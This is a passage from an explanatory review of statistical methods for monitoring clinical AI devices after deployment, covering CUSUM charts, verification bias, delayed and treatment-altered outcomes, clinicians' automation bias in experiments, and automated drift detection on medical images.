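In the formula, 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve for 5% and 80%. The rest of the numerator measures how much the miss rate varies by chance, and the denominator is the change to be detected. Only patients with the disease count towards an estimate of sensitivity, so the hospital must use the device on about 6,900 patients to collect 69 with the disease, which takes a little over eight months.

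The approximation slightly underestimates the number of patients needed. An exact calculation gives 78 diseased patients, with an alarm at 13 or more misses. Both figures assume that the hospital knows the old sensitivity precisely. If it has to estimate the old sensitivity from its own records, it needs about 157 diseased patients from before the fall and 157 from after it. Smaller falls take much longer to detect. A fall to 85% would require about 253 diseased patients, or two and a half years, even if the old sensitivity were known.

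### The cumulative sum chart

A test at the end of a fixed period delays the discovery of anything that goes wrong early in the period. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, make this point about surgeons' results and recommend a chart that staff update after every case, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. For a diagnostic device, the reviewer takes the diseased patients in order and keeps a running score:

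S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + w_t)

Each miss adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.693, to the score, and each detection adds ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.118. These weights compare the result's probability at the worse sensitivity with its probability at the better one, as in the calculation about the doctor, but use logarithms so that the reviewer can add them up. The score cannot fall below zero, so a long run of detections cannot push it low enough to hide a later decline in sensitivity.

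Six detections cancel one miss. At 90% sensitivity there are nine detections for every miss, and the score keeps returning to zero. At 80% there are only four, and the score climbs by an average of

0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118 = 0.0444

per diseased patient. Suppose the reviewer sets the alarm at 3. Dividing 3 by 0.0444 suggests that the chart will signal after roughly 68 verified diseased patients, meaning patients whose disease the reference standard has confirmed. The true average is lower, about 53, mainly because the floor at zero wipes out early runs of detections.

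The choice of alarm limit trades speed against false alarms. The averages below assume that the chart stands at zero when sensitivity falls.

| Alarm limit | Diseased patients from the fall to the alarm | Time | Diseased patients between false alarms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 4 months | 184 | 1.8 years |
| 3 | 53 | 6 months | 630 | 6 years |
| 4 | 75 | 9 months | 1,900 | 19 years |

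Statisticians call these averages the out-of-control and in-control run lengths, and *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes the choice of limit as a balance between them. Raising the limit from 3 to 4 triples the time between false alarms but allows about two more misses before the chart signals a real fall. The higher limit seems worthwhile if each false alarm leads the hospital to suspend the device, but not if it leads only to an afternoon of checking. *KAISEN* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for CUSUM charts applied to clinical risk models with artificial shifts. Doubling the limit cut false alarms from 59 to 11 but also cut detections from 41 to 38 of 48 runs.

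Run lengths vary widely around their average, which makes them hard for clinicians to interpret. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, propose instead fixing the probability of a false alarm over a set number of patients. They simulated 100,000 records of a hospital that performs as expected, noted the highest score in each, and set the limit so that only a chosen share of records, such as 5%, exceeded it. They did this for hospitals that treated 7, 42 or 105 relevant patients a year. Most charts had low power, and most of those for the smallest hospitals failed to signal a real decline within the year. The hospital in the example, with 100 diseased patients, would count as large by their measure.

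A plain CUSUM also blames the device when its patients become harder to diagnose. The risk-adjusted version that Hubig and colleagues describe gives each patient an individual probability of a miss, p. For the fall in the example, which multiplies the odds of a miss by 2.25, the weights become

miss: ln[2.25 / (1 + 1.25p)]; detection: ln[1 / (1 + 1.25p)]

When p is 10%, these weights are the same as before. A missed tumour adds only 0.41 if the device had a 40% chance of missing it, but 0.79 if the chance was 2%. The adjustment is only as accurate as the model that supplies p, and that model can drift too.

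### If doctors verify only the patients the device flags

So far the reviewer has known the true status of every diseased patient. If doctors verify only the flagged patients, the hospital confirms 90 cases a year before sensitivity falls and 80 a year afterward. The device detected every confirmed case, so sensitivity among verified patients is 100% in both periods, and the CUSUM stays at zero.

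The drop from 90 confirmed cases to 80 is visible but hard to interpret. Chance moves a count of 90 by about 9 in a typical year, and a slightly healthier group of patients would produce the same drop. Statisticians call the general problem verification bias, in which a test's result affects who receives a definitive diagnosis.

The direct remedy is to verify a random sample of cleared patients. A 5% audit would cover about 446 people a year and contain an average of 0.5 misses before the fall and 1 after it. Even after the fall, it would have a 36% chance of finding none. Each audited patient stands for 20 cleared patients, so a reviewer would count each miss found as 20. For a sound device, whose true sensitivity is 90%, the estimate would be 100% with no misses in the audit, 82% with one and 69% with two, so it would never be close to the true value.

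To detect the doubling with the earlier error rates, the audits would have to cover about 7,200 cleared patients, enough to expect about eight misses at the old rate. At 446 patients a year, that would take 16 years.

An audit can find more misses if it concentrates on the cleared patients whose scores were closest to the threshold. If half of all misses lay in the top tenth of cleared patients by score, auditing 446 people from that tenth would catch 2.5 misses a year on average instead of 0.5. But such an audit would overlook cancers in patients who scored far below the threshold, and a change in the scanner or the disease could well produce such errors. A safer design also includes a random sample of all cleared patients and weights the results to account for the different sampling rates.

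Another way to learn faster is to count something more common than a missed disease. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes a CUSUM for AI systems that grade the output of other clinical AI. It adds a point whenever a clinician in a random audit disagrees with the grade. Disagreements accumulate faster than missed cancers, but they are weaker evidence because a rise may reflect a change in the grading system, the clinical AI or the mix of cases.

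### When the answer arrives late

Suppose the hospital has to wait two years to learn each patient's true status. A chart with its alarm limit set at 3 then signals about two and a half years after the device's sensitivity falls. By then the device has missed about 51 patients, compared with 25 if its sensitivity had held. If the hospital learned each patient's status immediately, the same chart would signal after about 11 misses, compared with 5 if sensitivity had held. The delay therefore raises the number of additional misses from about 5 to about 25.

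Plotting results as they come in does not solve this. Doctors confirm most detections within weeks, so in the first two years after the device is introduced, almost all recorded results are successes.

Some of the delay is administrative. Hubig and colleagues report that in the German system for checking hospital quality, up to a year and a half could pass between an event and any intervention, because hospitals submitted a year's data at once and the agency compared annual averages. Continuous reporting can shorten this delay. Staff also sometimes documented several patients at once, and the documentation date often differed from the treatment date, so a chart could process cases in the wrong order.

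Better statistics can also save some time. In *CGR-CUSUM*, Gomon, Nelissen and colleagues (2022) developed a chart for survival data, which record how long each patient has gone without a failure, and tried it on the Dutch register of joint replacements. The chart tracks failures in continuous time, and they report that it detects problems faster than other common schemes. It suits hip implants because patients feel them fail. A missed cancer enters the data only when someone diagnoses it, so no chart can count it before then.

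### When treatment prevents the outcome

A tumour is there whether or not a device finds it, but many devices predict an event that doctors then try to prevent, such as sepsis or a return to hospital. Suppose the device in the example predicts which patients will deteriorate within a month. Without extra treatment, 100 patients would deteriorate, of whom the device flags 90 and misses 10. If staff treat all 1,080 flagged patients and treatment prevents half the deteriorations among them, 45 flagged patients deteriorate instead of 90, along with the 10 the device missed.

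The device identified 90 of the 100 patients at risk, and the treatment that followed prevented 45 of them from deteriorating. The record therefore shows that it flagged only 45 of the 55 patients who deteriorated, or 82%. The share of flagged patients who deteriorate falls from 8.3% to 4.2%. A reviewer who expected 90% sensitivity would wrongly conclude that the device had drifted. Measuring the baseline after the device is introduced solves only part of the problem. If doctors improved the treatment so that it prevented 60% of deteriorations among flagged patients, apparent sensitivity would fall again, to 78%, with no change in the device.

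Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues call this effect performativity in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023). Their example is an algorithm that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. Clinicians can book a follow-up appointment after five days or discharge the patient without one. If they tend to book appointments for high-risk patients, the observed positive predictive value is too low and the observed negative predictive value is too high.

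One remedy is to estimate what would have happened under each choice. One method weights each patient by the inverse of the probability of receiving the care they received. If one in ten high-risk patients went home without an appointment, each of those patients would count ten times. This works only if every kind of patient has some chance of each option, and if clinicians do not act on important information missing from the record. The second condition cannot be tested. The first is more likely to fail when the algorithm is more accurate, because clinicians then follow it more closely. Hospitals could meet both conditions by choosing treatment partly at random, but that is hard to justify when one option is clearly better for the patient.

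Feng and colleagues simulated a sudden change after 500 patients and compared a naive monitor, which ignored treatment, with six that accounted for it. The naive monitor was the fastest when the change affected everyone and among the slowest in some other cases. Its speed is weak evidence in its favor, because introducing the algorithm had already lowered the observed predictive value before the change. The most powerful monitors checked whether the algorithm's risk estimates were too extreme in any of several groups, but these can also raise an alarm over an algorithm that was slightly miscalibrated from the start. Assigning treatment at random sped up detection when the change affected patients who received an appointment and slowed it when the change affected those who did not.

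A simpler approach is to monitor only untreated patients, because treatment has not altered their outcomes. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that this can be valid if the monitor tracks calibration rather than overall accuracy and one of two conditions holds. The first is that, among patients with the same recorded information, treatment decisions do not depend on prognosis. The second is that untreated patients differ from the rest in a way that stays constant over time. The resulting bias is then also constant, so it cancels out when the monitor looks for a change.

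The approach works least well where clinicians trust the device most. In the 2022 simulations, some clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. This substantially delayed detection when risk changed most among high-risk patients, because few of them remained in the monitored group. In the hospital example, where staff treat every flagged patient, a reviewer could still see deteriorations among cleared patients rise from 10 to 20. But the reviewer could not tell whether a flagged patient who stayed well had needed the treatment, so an increase in false alarms would go unnoticed.

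### Testing many subgroups

A fall in average sensitivity may come from one group of patients, which is a reason to test each group separately, but each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm. If ten independent groups are each tested at the 5% significance level, a sound device has about a 40% chance of failing at least one test. The same calculation applies if the hospital repeats a single test every year for ten years.

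The simplest correction divides the 5% equally among the ten tests, so each gets 0.5%. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% then requires 124 diseased patients in each group instead of 69. If the groups are equal in size, each has only 10 diseased patients a year, so the test takes 12 years. Omitting the correction helps little, because an uncorrected test on one year's 10 patients has a power of only 12%.

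Subgroup tests are much more useful for large, concentrated failures. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 50% in one group and nowhere else, the hospital's overall figure drops only to 86%, and an overall test needs almost four years to detect it. Even after the correction, a test within the group needs 12 diseased patients, which takes a little over a year. Feng and colleagues (2023) add that the benefit depends on choosing the right groups in advance. A monitor that divides patients by age and sex may miss a failure confined to one scanner.

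The same reasoning applies to manufacturers, who can pool data from many hospitals. If ten hospitals like the one in the example shared a software fault that lowered sensitivity to 80%, together they would record the 69 diseased patients needed to detect it in under four weeks. If only one hospital had the problem, pooled sensitivity would fall from 90% to 89%, and detecting that would take more than five years. The affected hospital could detect its own drop in eight months, provided it had the verified outcomes.

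### The case for formal hypothesis tests

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should treat monitoring as formal hypothesis testing. This is a position paper and reports no trial of the method. Its argument runs as follows:

1. The performance of clinical AI declines after deployment, and the decline can harm patients.
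2. Current checks are manual, sporadic and reactive, so by the time clinicians notice a decline, the harm may already have occurred.
3. A formal test states its assumptions and error rates in advance, so others can reproduce it and a regulator can judge it.
4. Hospitals should therefore test separately for changes in the data and for declines in performance.

Dolin and colleagues propose two main tests of performance. One checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable margin since deployment, and the other checks whether it is now below a minimum standard. If tests on the data find a significant shift, the hospital tests performance. If performance has declined, the hospital looks for the affected subgroups. A further test compares the pattern of right and wrong predictions across kinds of patient, which can reveal a failure in some kinds of patient even when average performance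 is unchanged.

The third premise is the paper's main strength. A hospital that has to name a margin, an error rate and a sample size will find out before it starts whether its plan can work. If the hospital in the example tolerated a drop of five points, confirming that a ten-point drop exceeded the margin would take roughly 620 diseased patients from each period, or more than six years of data per period. Testing against a fixed minimum of 85% would take about 342 diseased patients, or three and a half years.

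The guarantee on error rates holds only under the test's assumptions, and each complication above makes at least one of them harder to meet. The performance tests need true labels for a representative set of patients. If doctors verify only flagged patients, measured sensitivity can be 100% even when every formula is applied correctly. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that labels are scarce and late, and suggest using substitutes such as an earlier outcome, or choosing the most informative patients to verify. They leave both as open problems, along with finding affected subgroups and detecting gradual drift. They also set aside causal analysis, which matters more than the paper acknowledges, because a 5% error rate limits mistakes due to chance but not bias. In the deterioration example, a valid test would correctly find that apparent sensitivity had fallen from 90% to 82%, and the hospital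 would withdraw a device that worked.

The tests also assume that patients within each period are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. Dolin and colleagues note that patients treated at the same site or around the same time resemble one another, which violates a similar assumption in conformal prediction, a rival method. They reject that method partly for this reason, but the objection also applies to their own tests.

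Testing performance only after detecting a shift in the inputs creates another risk. In the hospital example, the change affects 10 patients in 10,000, so a test on the inputs of all 10,000 could easily find no shift, and the performance test would never run. A hospital would do better to test performance on a schedule, and sooner if it detects a shift in the inputs.

Dolin and colleagues describe the margin test as useful for demonstrating sustained performance, but it starts from the assumption that performance is acceptable and looks for evidence against it. A hospital with very few verified patients would therefore almost always pass. To demonstrate that the device is still good enough, the hospital has to start from the assumption that it is not. If sensitivity is really 90%, showing that it exceeds 85% would take about 283 diseased patients, nearly three years' worth. This second test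 is more suitable for an autonomous device, because missing data count against continued use.

A CUSUM chart is a formal test that staff can consult after every patient if its limit is set to achieve a chosen false-alarm rate, as Hubig and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both do. Dolin and colleagues class the chart as a heuristic, a practical tool whose threshold often lacks a formal guarantee, which is true when someone picks the limit by habit. This dispute over methods matters less than the supply of verified outcomes. The methods are also still under development. FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes tools for detecting changed inputs and monitoring outputs as the goal of a research programme.

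## Experiments on clinicians checking AI output in real time

When a clinician sees every output, later review has to find only the errors that the clinician lets through. How many get through depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. A radiologist with this bias may call a harmless shadow a tumour because the software marked it, or overlook a tumour because the software marked nothing. Researchers measure the bias by showing clinicians incorrect output and counting how often they correct it.

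### Two experiments from 2023

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with the help of a purported AI system. The radiologists used BI-RADS categories, a standard measure of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the very experienced chose correctly 45.5% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the inexperienced 19.8%.

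The experiment compared wrong suggestions with right ones but did not test radiologists without suggestions, so it cannot show how many of the 12 mammograms they would have misjudged on their own.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states written cases of acute respiratory failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. With these explanations, the biased model lowered accuracy by 9.1 points instead of 11.3, a difference that could be due to chance. According to Healthcare Dive, nearly 67% of the participants did not know that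 a model could be systematically biased.

Clinicians in this experiment scored about 14 points lower with bad advice than with good advice, compared with 37 to 60 points lower in the mammography experiment. Jabbour's clinicians had symptoms, examination findings and laboratory results as well as an X-ray, so a wrong prediction was more likely to conflict with other evidence. That may explain much of the difference, although the tasks and scoring also differed.

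### Cancers the software does not mark

Later work tested clinicians on real errors made by commercial AI software. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had 10 readers from the NHS breast screening programme read 60 mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with the software's prompts. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. On the 14 cancers that the software had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the software and 39% with it.

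These figures give a rough division of the software's misses. Of every 100, readers caught about 39 with the software and would have caught about 32 more without it. They missed the other 29 either way. (This assumes that the software never helped a reader find a cancer it had not marked.)

The readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% on 14 healthy women whom the software had wrongly marked, which would be surprising if they had simply followed the prompts. An example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests a reason. The software marked areas on a normal mammogram but gave them suspicion scores of only 10% and 35%. Six of the 10 readers had marked something suspicious unaided, but only two did with the software, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

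Both changes would also follow if readers recalled fewer women in the second round. All of them read unaided first, so the order may have contributed. The eye-tracking results do not settle this. On the missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second with the software and 0.47 times without it. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane takes this as evidence that the visual search contracted, but a 6% drop seems too small to explain on its own the loss of nearly half the detections.

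### Attempts to reduce the bias

Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues tested two remedies in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI recommendations, and finally with heatmaps showing the image areas that most influenced the model. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) reports that radiologists followed the altered recommendation in 36.1% of cases when it first appeared, and that heatmaps cut this to 17.8%. The rate fell most among the least experienced radiologists, from 41.7% to 20.0%.

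This contradicts Jabbour's result on explanations. A heatmap on a mammogram points to evidence that a radiologist can inspect, which may make it more useful there. However, the radiologists always saw the heatmaps in the last of three rounds on the same images, so practice could account for some of the improvement, even though the rounds were at least a month apart.

The other remedy was to have radiologists record their own reading before they saw the AI's. Pesapane's experiment gives this little support, although he calls it the cheapest protection available. Radiologists who read first still moved from a correct answer to the wrong recommendation in 33.9% of cases, close to the 36.1% for those who saw the AI's reading first. The comparison is not exact because the two rates count slightly different things.

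Training does not remove the effect either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review from 2026, describes a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Physicians who received a language model's suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received its ordinary suggestions. The trial had no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether the course made the effect smaller.

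Experience may protect clinicians better against false alarms than against misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers assessed brain scans with and without AI. Of the scans on which the software had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable without the software but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable in both cases. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

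### Doctors who stopped unsafe doses

The highest catch rate comes from a simulated intensive care ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors each treated six simulated patients with sepsis, using a mannequin, a monitor and a paper chart. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, and then saw an AI recommendation. They said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically, which makes the experiment unusually relevant to autonomous dosing.

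The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses, or 92% counting the cases where they asked for a senior opinion. An experimenter playing a nurse then tried to talk them out of their decisions and succeeded only 5% of the time.

The errors were easy to recognise. Festor and colleagues defined unsafe doses as extreme ones and acknowledge that this may inflate the result. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), a companion paper, reports that doctors who tried the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. The participants also had no time pressure and knew that nobody had yet evaluated the AI prospectively. The 83% is therefore a catch rate for gross errors under good conditions, and it is weak evidence of how often doctors would catch a dose that is slightly too high for hours.

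The same doctors would have stopped 29% of the safe doses. If 1 dose in 100 were unsafe, then out of every 1,000 doses they would stop about 8 unsafe ones and about 287 safe ones. Stopping a safe dose may do no harm if the doctor's own choice is equally good, but it is a loss if the device's choice is better.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Their median score was 74% with conventional resources and 76% when they could also use the language model GPT-4. The model alone scored 92%. The trial is better evidence than COCIR had for its similar claim about PCR software, but it used only six cases and no real patients.

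### From experiments to routine work

In the experiments with planted errors, at least 30% of the test suggestions were wrong. The software had erred on 28 of Taib's 60 mammograms. A marketed device should err much less often. The catch rate in clinical use could therefore be lower, because a clinician who has agreed with a device 500 times in a row has little reason to examine the next output closely, like the driver in COCIR's example. It could also be higher, because a clinician treating a real patient has more reason to be careful than a volunteer in a reading room. *Augmentation or erosion?* therefore treats the mammography experiments as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but does not use their figures as estimates for screening.

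There is little evidence from practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a randomised trial with real patients, tested whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The paper calls this compelling evidence against direct adoption. The result is evidence against wholesale copying, but the analysis did not measure how doctors responded to known errors, so it does not show how often they caught them. For some tasks, even laboratory figures are missing. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) found no experiment that had exposed sonographers to deliberately wrong suggestions during live scanning.

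### Errors that no reader could catch

A careful clinician can catch an error when evidence against it is available at the time, such as a visible tumour or a blood pressure that makes the recommended dose clearly wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Some output cannot be verified at all when it is given, such as a prediction that a patient will stay well for a month. A dose may also look reasonable each morning but damage the kidneys over six months. A more attentive clinician would not catch an error in either case, because the evidence does not exist yet.

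A change in an error rate is different because clinicians may be able to catch each error. In the earlier hospital example, where misses rose from 10 to 20 a year, a clinician could correct every miss among their own patients without noticing the rise.

Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Errors on this scale could go unnoticed because clinicians saw the false alerts one at a time and had no alert to question when the model missed a case.

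A device can do exactly what its developers trained it to do and still have a fault that clinicians cannot see. The same review describes an algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their health costs. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that predicting illness directly would raise the proportion of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor looking at one patient's score could not have seen this error, because it appeared only when groups were compared.

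Real-time checking therefore does more to reduce the harm from a declining device than to reveal the decline. If clinicians in the hospital example caught 39% of the device's misses, as Taib's readers did with the software, about 6 a year would get through before the fall in sensitivity and 12 after it. If they caught 71%, about 3 would get through before and 6 after. The number doubles in both cases, but someone still has to count these misses to detect the decline.

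### What a hospital loses without the clinician's check

Keeping clinicians in the loop can be justified even if they don't catch every error. RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* (2025) describes an experiment by Gommers and colleagues in which 12 radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support than without it, and spent more time on the regions that contained real lesions. Good prompts can evidently direct attention as well as dull it. For an autonomous device, however, the relevant comparison is between clinicians using the device and the device working alone, as in Goh's trial.

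Clinicians also know things that the stored data may not show. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026) describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with AI-assisted ultrasound. The software's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. An operator may know that a patient moved or that the view was poor, while a reviewer who later sees only the saved image may blame the software. Siontis and colleagues want clinicians to report local problems of this kind.

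Clinicians' corrections are also useful data. In the hospital example, clinicians who caught 39% of the misses would add about 4 device errors to the record in the year before the device's performance fell and 8 in the year after. Doctors could confirm many of these within weeks. The numbers are too small to prove a decline at one hospital, but a manufacturer could pool them across many. If the device clears patients without a clinician, there are no corrections to collect.

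Automation bias distorts override records because clinicians do not override the errors they accept. A falling override rate could mean that the device has improved or that its users have stopped checking its output. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision. Reviewers could then count how often clinicians abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI result, and how often the AI helped them correct an error. Reading the images before seeing the AI result did little to protect Pesapane's radiologists, but it would make this count possible.

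## Tests of automated monitoring methods

When a device clears patients without a clinician, software can still check every case, but it usually has no correct answer to compare against. Developers can compare new inputs with a baseline, watch the device's outputs, estimate its accuracy from indirect signs, or measure its accuracy on patients whose true status doctors have established. Only the last method counts errors directly, and it is the slowest. Researchers have mostly tested the other three on old hospital data or deliberately altered images, where they know what changed and when.

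### Comparing new inputs with a baseline

An input monitor stores a batch of inputs from a period when the device worked well and tests whether a new batch plausibly came from the same distribution. Scans contain too many pixels to compare directly, so the software first condenses each one to a short list of numbers, often those that a neural network computes while producing a diagnosis.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, ran a two-sample test of this kind on chest X-rays:

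1. Take 200 baseline X-rays and 200 new ones, and condense each to 64 numbers.
2. Pass the numbers through 256 wave-shaped functions, written φ, and measure the distance between the two groups' averages: D = ‖mean φ(baseline) − mean φ(new)‖².
3. Pool the 400 X-rays, shuffle them into two random groups of 200 and calculate D again. Do this 999 times.
4. Count the shuffles, b, in which D was at least as large as in the real grouping. The p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + 999).

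If nothing has changed, the real grouping is equivalent to another random shuffle, so its D will rank among the largest 5% only about 5% of the time. With b = 12, p is 0.013, and a monitor set at the usual 5% level raises an alarm. The test uses wave-shaped functions because data can change without changing the plain average. If half the new X-rays were brighter and half darker, average brightness would stay the same, but the average of a curved function of brightness would change. On unaltered X-rays, the test raised a false alarm in one or two of every 30 runs, close to the expected 5%.

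*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) compared three detectors on 130,486 retinal images from California, taken to screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The best detector was a neural network classifier trained to tell baseline images from new ones. The researchers then tested it on images it had not seen, and if it did better than guessing, they concluded that the baseline and new images differed.

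Each induced change restricted the new batch to one kind of image or patient. With 500 training images and 500 test images from each batch, the classifier always detected a restriction to the lowest acceptable image quality, or to patients with other conditions such as cataract. When the new batch contained only women, it needed 30,000 training images to detect the change 79% of the time.

Partial changes are harder to detect. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario. They replaced a growing share of the new batch with X-rays of men and applied a test that combined the images with the device's outputs. With 4,000 images in each batch, the test raised an alarm only once they had replaced 40% of the new batch, and with 500 images it never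 did. Kore and colleagues note that a small provider might need months to take 4,000 X-rays.

### Watching the outputs

The simplest output monitor counts the patients a device flags and compares the count with control limits. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) explains that such limits are meant to separate ordinary variation from variation with a special cause. If a device normally flags 10% of patients, it should flag about 100 in a month with 1,000 patients, and limits set at three standard deviations would be 72 and 128. A tripled recall rate, like the one that followed the mammography software update described earlier, would exceed the upper limit in the first month. The monitor would miss the fall in sensitivity in the earlier hospital example, because that fall barely changed the number of patients flagged.

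A fuller monitor applies the two-sample test to the whole distribution of scores. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) did this with the records of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals, using a model that predicted which patients would die in hospital within two weeks. Switching to a more sensitive troponin test (a blood test for heart damage) at two hospitals caused no detectable shift in the scores. At another hospital, the scores did shift when doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests, BNP and D-dimer, a change that a manufacturer watching only for new equipment would have missed.

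Subasri and colleagues detected no shift when they compared the whole COVID-19 pandemic period with earlier years, but a rolling 14-day window detected one in April 2020, during Ontario's first wave and lockdown. Short windows detect brief changes that long ones dilute, but they contain fewer patients, and testing every day creates many more opportunities for false alarms.

Output monitoring does not detect errors that offset each other. If a device misses ten more cancers and wrongly flags ten more healthy people, the number of flags is unchanged. The count can also rise without any decline in the device's performance, such as when the disease becomes more common.

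### Estimating accuracy without a reference standard

A device's own confidence scores give one estimate of its accuracy. If it assigns a 3% risk of disease to each of 100 patients it clears, and its probabilities are well calibrated, it should have missed about three cases. Drift can make this estimate wrong because the probabilities were calibrated before it occurred. If patients with the same scans now have a 6% risk, the estimate will still be three missed cases when the device has missed about six.

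Badea and colleagues tested how well changes in a classifier's confidence predict harm. They applied ten kinds of alteration, such as blur and rotation, to 2,000 chest X-rays at three strengths each. They measured harm with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. For each signal, they fitted a line relating it to harm across nine kinds of alteration on one classifier, then used that line to predict the harm from the tenth kind on another classifier. The change in average predicted probability was the best signal, with an average error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for guessing the mean harm.

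That is a real improvement, though partly because the Brier score is calculated from the same probabilities. The result did not carry over to other measures of harm. One of these is AUROC, the chance that a device gives a randomly chosen diseased patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. When Badea and colleagues used the same signal to predict losses of AUROC, the error was 1.63 times that of guessing the mean. A manufacturer therefore has to decide which kind of decline it wants to detect before it chooses a signal.

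Comparing a device's output with that of other models gives a second estimate of its reliability. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) applies this method to software that detects bleeding in the brain. Several independently trained sub-models read the same scan as the device. The number that agree with the device determines the confidence level for that case, and each level has a suggested next step for staff. The method doesn't require verified diagnoses or access to the device's internal workings, so it is practical for hospitals that buy closed commercial software.

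Checking a device against a second model is useful only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 10 of the same 100 bleeds. If their errors are independent, the second model will catch about nine of the device's ten misses. If both tend to miss the same faint bleeds, it may catch only two, and the other eight will look like confident agreement. Training the models separately reduces this risk but does not remove it, because they can learn the same errors from similar scans and labels.

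### Measuring accuracy on a verified sample

To measure a device's accuracy directly, reviewers sample recent cases, have doctors establish the true diagnoses, and compare them with the device's output. Statistical methods can determine how many cases are needed, but two problems can make a sample of any size unreliable.

The sample of alerts that reviewers check can stop resembling the patients. Kore and colleagues give the example of a hospital where 90% of patients are men and which checks 90 alerts for men and 10 for women each month. If 7 of the men's alerts and 2 of the women's are false, the overall false-alert rate is 9%. If the population changed until 90% were women, the true rate would be about 19%, but a hospital that kept the old sampling plan would still measure 9%. An input alarm is useful here because it prompts reviewers to redraw the sample.

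The other problem is drift in the labels. Large studies seldom pay doctors to recheck every scan and instead use software to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports. If radiologists start to word their reports differently, the software may mislabel the scans, which can make the device seem to have changed when it has not, or hide a real change. Kore and colleagues raise this concern, and it applies to their own study, which took its labels from reports in this way.

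### Inputs can shift without harm

COVID-19 visibly changed chest X-rays, as a new pattern of lung damage became common and patients with other illnesses stayed away. In Kore and colleagues' data, the combined test detected this shift after a delay, while the classifier's average AUROC over 14 findings barely changed. This result is suggestive but not conclusive, because the 14 findings came from a list that predates COVID-19 and their average could not show whether the classifier handled the new disease well.

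Badea and colleagues provide a cleaner demonstration. Their type of classifier condenses an X-ray to a list of numbers, h, and then calculates its outputs as weighted sums, Wh + b. Adding any change δ for which Wδ = 0 alters the list but none of the outputs. They added such changes to the condensed X-rays in six trials. The test on the condensed X-rays raised an alarm in all six, and the test on the outputs never did.

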